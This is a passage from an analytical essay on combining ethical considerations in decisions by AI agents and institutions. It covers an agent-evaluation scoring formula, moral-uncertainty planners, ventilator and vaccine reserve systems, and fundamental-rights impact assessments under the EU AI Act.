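The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but these results don't show that it made the decisions more ethical, since a penalty that did nothing wouldn't have reduced accuracy at all. The researchers expected the most ethical results from overriding the network with a fixed moral rule, but they didn't measure this independently. Their ratings are also debatable. "Intention" is supposed to describe whoever performs the act, yet for admissions they rated it partly by the applicant's statement of purpose. They acknowledge that real uses would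 need ethicists to choose the ratings and weights.

Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, a framework for evaluating AI agents that came out in November 2026, report both a profile and a total. Evaluators score an agent from 0 to 10 on each of five dimensions and then calculate

$$E = 0.25A + 0.25H + 0.20T + 0.15P + 0.15R$$

The letters stand for preserving human autonomy, avoiding harm, transparency, privacy, and accountability (here $R$). Evaluators report the scores with the evidence for them, so a reader can see which dimension is weak. But no dimension has a minimum score, so an agent with a zero for privacy and full marks elsewhere gets 8.5 out of 10.

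Each dimension's score is an average of four or five items, each rated 0, 1 or 2. One of the four items for avoiding harm is whether the agent refuses directly harmful requests. An agent that scores 0 on this item but does everything else perfectly gets 7.5 for avoiding harm and about 9.4 overall. The agent would still pass if the rule required at least 7 on every dimension, so a rule meant to exclude it would need a minimum for the individual item.

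Pallikala and Hariprasad say that the scores don't replace a risk analysis for the specific use, and they haven't yet tested the framework on real agents. They plan to have two evaluators rate the same material separately, which would show whether people apply the items consistently but not whether privacy should have a weight of 15%.

### The agent still has to do one thing

The main objection to keeping considerations separate is that an agent eventually has to act. The clinic has one course of painkiller, and any rule for choosing who gets it also settles how the patients' gains compare. A critic can add that some of these rules use a single score. Maximin does, and a veto can too if a designer rescales the value of every action to between 0 and 1 and then adds 1 for each permitted action. Every permitted action then scores higher than every forbidden one. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child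 Proposal* studies adjustments of this kind, which keep forbidden actions below the best permitted one.

The critic is right about this, so to test whether a rule keeps considerations apart, it is better to check whether a good enough rating on one can make up for a bad rating on another than to count the numbers. Among the original plans, multiplying the patients' gains selects C, and so does requiring a minimum of three days each. But if a new plan is worth (12, 2), multiplying gives it 24 points against 16 for C, so the clinic switches. The minimum still rules the new plan out, because it guarantees the second patient three days however much the first would gain.

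A veto triggered by one bad rating also holds however many of the other ratings are reassuring. The clinic whose agent wanted to share a patient's record can then tell her that it withheld the record because she refused permission.

Combining the ratings late also keeps disagreements visible for longer. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) combines them early. A language model judges possible actions from five moral perspectives, including care ethics and social justice, and a formula merges the judgments into one reward for training an agent. The formula, taken from methods for combining sensor readings, reduces the influence of a perspective that conflicts with the rest. This makes sense for thermometers, since one that disagrees with four others is probably broken. But if an action is acceptable from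 four moral perspectives and objectionable from the fifth because nobody asked the patient, that objection may be important, and the merged reward does not show it.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that also ends with one number, but calculates it at a later stage. The planner first finds the Pareto-optimal policies, then applies Hansson's hypothetical retrospection to each. An outcome receives a complaint under a moral theory if another policy could have led to a better outcome and also looked better in advance. To calculate a policy's "non-acceptability", the planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of complaints against it and adds up the results. It chooses the policy with the lowest total.

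The planner was tested on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Hal is likely to die without it, and Carla would face a smaller risk if he took hers. When both lives counted equally, the planner chose to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on theft raised this to 0.237 without changing the decision. Under a rule that allowed theft if Hal compensated Carla, the planner had him leave as much money as he could.

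A total above zero means every available policy is open to some complaint. The planner can therefore help answer Nussbaum's tragic question, whether any option is free from serious wrongdoing, as well as the obvious question of what to do. Kolker and colleagues contrast the planner with a system that treats a moral principle as a constraint, which may find no solution in such a case.

The tests also show how lexical priority can hide a dilemma. Any chance of saving Hal justified the risk to Carla when his life came first, but he had to wait at home when hers did. Either way, the non-acceptability fell to zero because the ranking blocked every complaint from the lower-ranked side. The result no longer showed that the choice was hard, even though someone could still die.

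An agent that keeps its options open also has a reason to consult a person, who then has a choice to make. The agent could first remove every option that fails a minimum, then drop those that another option dominates, and compare the rest under several sets of weights. It acts if the same option comes out best under every set. Otherwise, it can tell the doctor that A gives all the relief to one patient, B gives it all to the other, and C gives each of them less than half as much, whereas scores of 5, 5 and 4 alone would give the doctor no reason to consider C.

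In large systems, people can decide how to balance competing considerations once, when they set policy. Wang describes a 2020 study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of ways to allocate donor livers, recording deaths, differences in access between regions, and how far the organs travelled. They ruled out policies that were worse than another in every respect and left transplant policymakers to choose among the rest. Each remaining policy would still rank patients automatically when a liver arrived, often by a single score, so the organ would not deteriorate while people debated the value of fairness.

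An agent that can't wait needs a rule for what to do when no option passes or when different weights favor different options. Software that handles medical records can usually wait until someone answers, but a moving car has no neutral option, so Geisslinger and colleagues let their planner exceed the maximum acceptable risk when every trajectory does. Designers must also decide how often the agent should interrupt people. Checking a wider range of weights identifies more hard choices, but it also produces more requests, which increases approval fatigue.

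## How can institutions decide without one overall ranking?

A hospital that is short of ventilators doesn't have to use the same order of priority for all of them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of economists argued that using more than one order could settle some of the disputes about who should come first.

### Points for ventilators

Many American plans for rationing ventilators put all patients in a single order. The leading formula, which the critical-care doctor Douglas White and colleagues published in 2009, adds up points for a patient's risk of dying, chronic illness and age. Patients with the fewest points come first. *Leaving No Ethical Value Behind* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a woman between 61 and 74 with a SOFA score of seven and no chronic illness. Her SOFA score adds two points, and her age and chronic illness categories together add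 four, for a total of six. According to *Categorized Priority Systems* (Sönmez, Pathak and colleagues), at least 25 states had a point system in their enacted or proposed guidelines during the pandemic.

The plans disagreed about essential workers, such as nurses. These workers take risks for other people, and those who recover can help save more patients. Michigan put them first. New York and Minnesota gave them no priority because, if they had priority, they might use every ventilator. New York's task force rejected a rule that could leave none for "community members, including children". Massachusetts specified its other points exactly but called for "heightened priority" for frontline workers without saying how much.

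Pathak and colleagues blame the single ranking, which applies the same priorities to every ventilator. A plan therefore can't put essential workers first for some ventilators and ignore occupation for the rest. Points are also assigned to individuals, so they can't be used to set a goal for the treated group as a whole, such as including disabled patients in proportion to their share of the population.

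### How a reserve system works

A reserve system divides the supply into parts, each with its own order of priority. A hospital sets one up in four steps:

1. It chooses the categories, for example one open to everyone and one for essential workers.
2. It decides how many ventilators each category gets.
3. It writes an order of priority for each category.
4. It decides which category to fill first, and then fills them in turn, skipping anyone who already has a ventilator.

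Suppose there are ten ventilators and twenty patients, numbered from 1 (the best chance of survival) to 20 (the worst). Patients 2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 14, 15 and 18 are essential workers. Six ventilators are open to everyone and go to patients in numerical order. The other four form a reserve and go to essential workers first, then to other patients, in numerical order within each group.

If the hospital fills the open category first, patients 1 to 6 get ventilators, and three of them are essential workers. The reserve then goes to the next four essential workers, patients 9, 11, 14 and 15. If the hospital fills the reserve first, it goes to patients 2, 4, 6 and 9, and the open ventilators go to patients 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10.

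| Rule | Essential workers treated | Others treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 2, 4, 6, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| Essential workers always first | 2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 14, 15, 18 | 1, 3 |
| Reserve of four, filled last | 2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 14, 15 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Reserve of four, filled first | 2, 4, 6, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 |

Filling the reserve first has the same result as having no reserve, because its four places go to essential workers who would have got a ventilator anyway. Filling it last gives essential workers three more ventilators, which would otherwise have gone to patients 7, 8 and 10. Pathak and colleagues prove more generally that filling a category earlier is worse for the people it favours. They recommend filling a reserve last if it is meant as an extra boost, and first if it is meant only to guarantee a minimum.

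Details of a lottery that look purely administrative can also change who gets treated. In one of their examples, 60 essential workers and 60 other patients need 60 ventilators. The hospital reserves half of the ventilators for essential workers and allocates both halves by lottery. Essential workers get 45 if the hospital fills the reserve last. They get 40 if it fills the reserve first and then draws a new lottery for the rest. But if it fills the reserve first and uses the same draw for both halves, they get only about 30, the same as with no reserve, because the workers with the best lottery numbers take the reserved ventilators and the remaining workers have worse numbers than most of the other patients.

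People who run reserve systems have often missed such effects. Boston used to reserve half the places at each school for children who lived nearby. In 2013, after officials realised how much the order of filling places mattered, the city abandoned the reserve.

### Would a smaller bonus do the same job?

New York might have been able to compromise without a reserve by giving essential workers a few extra points instead of absolute priority. An example from Pathak, Persad and colleagues (2022), in *Reserve system design for allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic*, can be used to test this. A hospital has 100 intensive-care beds for 80 essential workers and 120 other patients, and clinical scores are spread evenly over the same range in both groups. With no priority, essential workers get 40 beds. If the hospital reserves 20 beds for essential workers and fills those last, they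 get 52.

A single ranking can produce the same split. If every essential worker gets a bonus worth a quarter of the range of clinical scores, beds go to 52 essential workers (the top 65%) and 48 others (the top 40%). The claim that one ranking rules out compromise is therefore too strong.

The two methods give different results when the shortage gets worse. Suppose the same 200 patients need 20 beds. With the same bonus, the 20 essential workers in the top quarter of their group all rank above everyone else, so they take every bed. A 20% reserve would set aside four beds for essential workers. The other 16 would go by clinical score, with six or seven going to essential workers and nine or ten to the others. The bonus leads to the result that New York feared, while the reserve limits how many beds can depend on occupation. A task force could lower the bonus as beds ran out, but would have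 to keep recalculating it.

The reserve doesn't guarantee beds for other patients, because essential workers could still take all the open beds if their clinical scores were better. Guaranteeing beds for the rest of the community requires a separate reserve. Sönmez and colleagues also suggest a small category of beds assigned by lottery among all patients who could benefit, so that none of them is without hope. White, who designed the leading point system, co-wrote the paper.

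### Where governments used reserves

Medicine already had one reserve system before the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2014, the American transplant network began reserving the top 20% of donated kidneys for the adults expected to live longest after a transplant. During the pandemic, the use of reserves spread through the allocation of vaccines rather than ventilators. In October 2020, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that states set aside 10% of doses for hard-hit areas, and more than a dozen states and local authorities adopted some kind of reserve.

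States' rules varied widely. Massachusetts reserved 20% of its vaccines for hard-hit communities, in addition to their share of the general supply. Tennessee initially reserved 10% for such counties, then cut this to 5%. California divided all its doses between four groups of communities, with 40% for the most vulnerable quarter and 20% for each of the others.

Connecticut's rules show how misleading a reserve's headline percentage can be. In early 2021, the state announced a 10% reserve for vulnerable communities on top of their general share, and then a 25% reserve that only guaranteed a minimum. If those communities would have received 20% of the doses without a reserve, the 10% reserve raises their share to 28%, while the 25% reserve raises it only to 25%. The 25% reserve gives them more doses than the 10% reserve only if they would otherwise have received less than about 17%.

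Pathak and colleagues take the rapid adoption as evidence of the method's merits. It does show that officials could agree on reserves, which was much of the point. But they list the states' rules without measuring whether more people in hard-hit areas got vaccinated, and they had proposed the method and promoted it to the officials. A reserved dose helps only if someone takes it, and they note that once vaccines became plentiful, other barriers to vaccination needed different remedies.

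### Are the reserves just weights?

Someone still has to decide how large each reserve should be. In the example with 100 beds, if the hospital fills the reserve for essential workers last, every ten beds added to it shift six from other patients to essential workers, until every essential worker has one. The size of the reserve therefore has much of the effect of a weight. The order of filling also has some of this effect, since a reserve of 20 gives essential workers 52 beds if it is filled last and 40 if it is filled first.

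Points and reserves still require people to agree on different things. A task force using points must decide how much survival an occupation is worth, while one using a reserve must decide how many beds to set aside. Members who disagree about why nurses deserve priority can still agree to reserve 20 beds. Sönmez and colleagues propose that the public help choose the categories and their sizes, that medical factors determine the order of patients within each category, and that allocation experts check whether the order in which the categories are filled has the intended effect.

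The result may be hard to justify to a particular patient. In the example with ten ventilators, patient 7 goes without one while patient 15, who is less likely to survive, gets one. The hospital can tell patient 7 that it set four aside for essential workers. If she asks why it was four instead of two, the hospital may have to say that the committee settled on four as a compromise.

Single scores are still used within the categories. The National Academies defined hard-hit areas with an index of social vulnerability, and most plans for allocating ventilators would use a clinical score within each category. If that score were SOFA, which overestimated deaths among Black patients, the error would affect every category that used it.

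A more basic limit is that a reserve works only when there is something to divide. A hospital with one ventilator can't give 40% of it to essential workers, though it could draw lots to decide which category gets it. Kidneys arrive one at a time, but enough arrive over a year to give each category its share. A reserve can't settle whether to send a patient's record to a research collection after she has refused, because sending even part of it would override her refusal.

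An institution can, however, divide its reviewers' time among several rankings. Suppose the office that handles requests for patient records gets four hundred a year and can examine forty. It could examine the twenty with the highest totals, the ten with the worst ratings for consent and the ten with the worst ratings for fairness. Request A, which scored only 29 in total but 80 on consent, would then have a good chance of reaching a member of staff, who would still have to decide what to do with it.

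### Rating each right separately

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result and what they would do about it. The article doesn't specify how to rate the effects or whether to combine them.

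*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes a template that rates each right separately. Experts judge how probable the harm is and how much of the group at risk it could reach, and a grid combines these into a level of likelihood. They also judge how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to undo, and a second grid combines these into a level of severity. A third grid combines likelihood and severity into a rating for that right, from low to very high. Mantelero uses words instead of numbers because he thinks nobody can measure these effects precisely.

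The template uses the share of the group at risk rather than the absolute number of people. Mantelero criticises a model from the Alan Turing Institute that puts any harm to 10,000 people or fewer in its lowest band for scale. If a health service's software discriminated against all 5,000 people with a rare disease, the harm would fall in that band even though it affected the whole group.

Mantelero rejects a composite index of all the rights because a small effect on one right can't compensate for a large effect on another. For example, a lender can't excuse a discriminatory credit score by storing the data securely. He makes the same complaint about Canada's questionnaire, where by his count effects on rights could contribute at most 20 of the 126 points then available.

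Within a single right, the template does let a low rating on one factor partly offset a high rating on another. Depending on how the experts fill in the grids, a very grave harm may be rated moderate because it is improbable or would affect few of the people at risk. This loses less information than combining the ratings for privacy and equality would, but the office should still keep the four ratings behind each level.

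### What happens when two rights conflict

Suppose a city wants to use software to decide which families get financial help. The software may treat some ethnic groups unfairly, but the city can't test for this without data on ethnicity, which many applicants would rather not give. The city's experts rate three designs:

| Effect on | No data on ethnicity | Data from every applicant | Data from volunteers |
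|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High | Low | Medium |
| Data protection | Low | High | Low |

If the city turned the levels into numbers and added them, the first two designs would tie. Under Mantelero's template, neither is acceptable as it stands, because each has a high impact on one right. The city therefore has a reason to look for a third design. One that uses data from volunteers detects less discrimination than one that uses data from everyone, but none of its impacts is rated high. The city would then try to reduce the remaining risk of discrimination, rate the design again, and ask whether it could help the families just as well without AI.

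When no such design exists, Mantelero turns to balancing, the proportionality test that European courts already apply to limits on rights. He insists that this test come after the ratings and stay separate from them. A competing interest may prevail and justify a high impact on data protection, but the rating remains high. He criticises a Dutch government model for letting an algorithm's effectiveness count in its favour too easily. Showing that tracking drivers cuts costs, for example, doesn't make the tracking less intrusive or justify it.

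The city must still make an overall judgment, but it has to explain why one right should give way to the other in this case, and a court can examine that explanation.

In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) try to make it easier to judge how serious an interference with a fundamental right is. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with her private life, filming her there interferes more, and filming her through her living-room window interferes even more. At some point, a court will call the interference a violation.

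They propose rating severity as low, medium or high on many criteria, in three groups. The first covers what the law indicates, including how long a breach lasts and whether it is reversible. The second covers how serious the breach seems to society, the affected groups and the individuals themselves. The third covers effects on people's lives, such as lost money, lost time and damage to their health.

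Malgieri and Santos give no formula for combining these ratings and leave the overall judgment to a person who considers all the circumstances. This leaves room for unusual cases but gives little guidance when the criteria conflict. If most residents see no problem with the city's software but one minority finds it humiliating, two careful assessors could reach different conclusions. They could also count the same fact twice, since reversibility and the number of people involved each appear in more than one group. And they would leave out whether the city meant to interfere with anyone's rights, because under the framework intent is relevant to the fine but not to the severity. Someone who thinks a deliberate wrong is worse than an accidental one would have to record intent separately.

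### Who decides?

Under Article 27, the organisation that wants to use the system carries out the assessment. Legal scholars disagree about whether a private company should balance other people's rights. Raphaël Gellert has defended the practice in data protection, and Bart van der Sloot has criticised it. A company has an interest in the result, but if it could not weigh rights in advance, people would often have to wait for a court to do so after they had been harmed.

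The organisation must send its results to a market surveillance authority. Mantelero objects that the Act departs from the usual practice of making such assessments transparent and gives the people affected too small a role. The European Parliament had wanted organisations other than small businesses to involve representatives of those people, and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. In the final text, this became only a line in the preamble that organisations "could involve" these representatives where appropriate. The city could therefore rate every right separately without asking any of the families which design they prefer.
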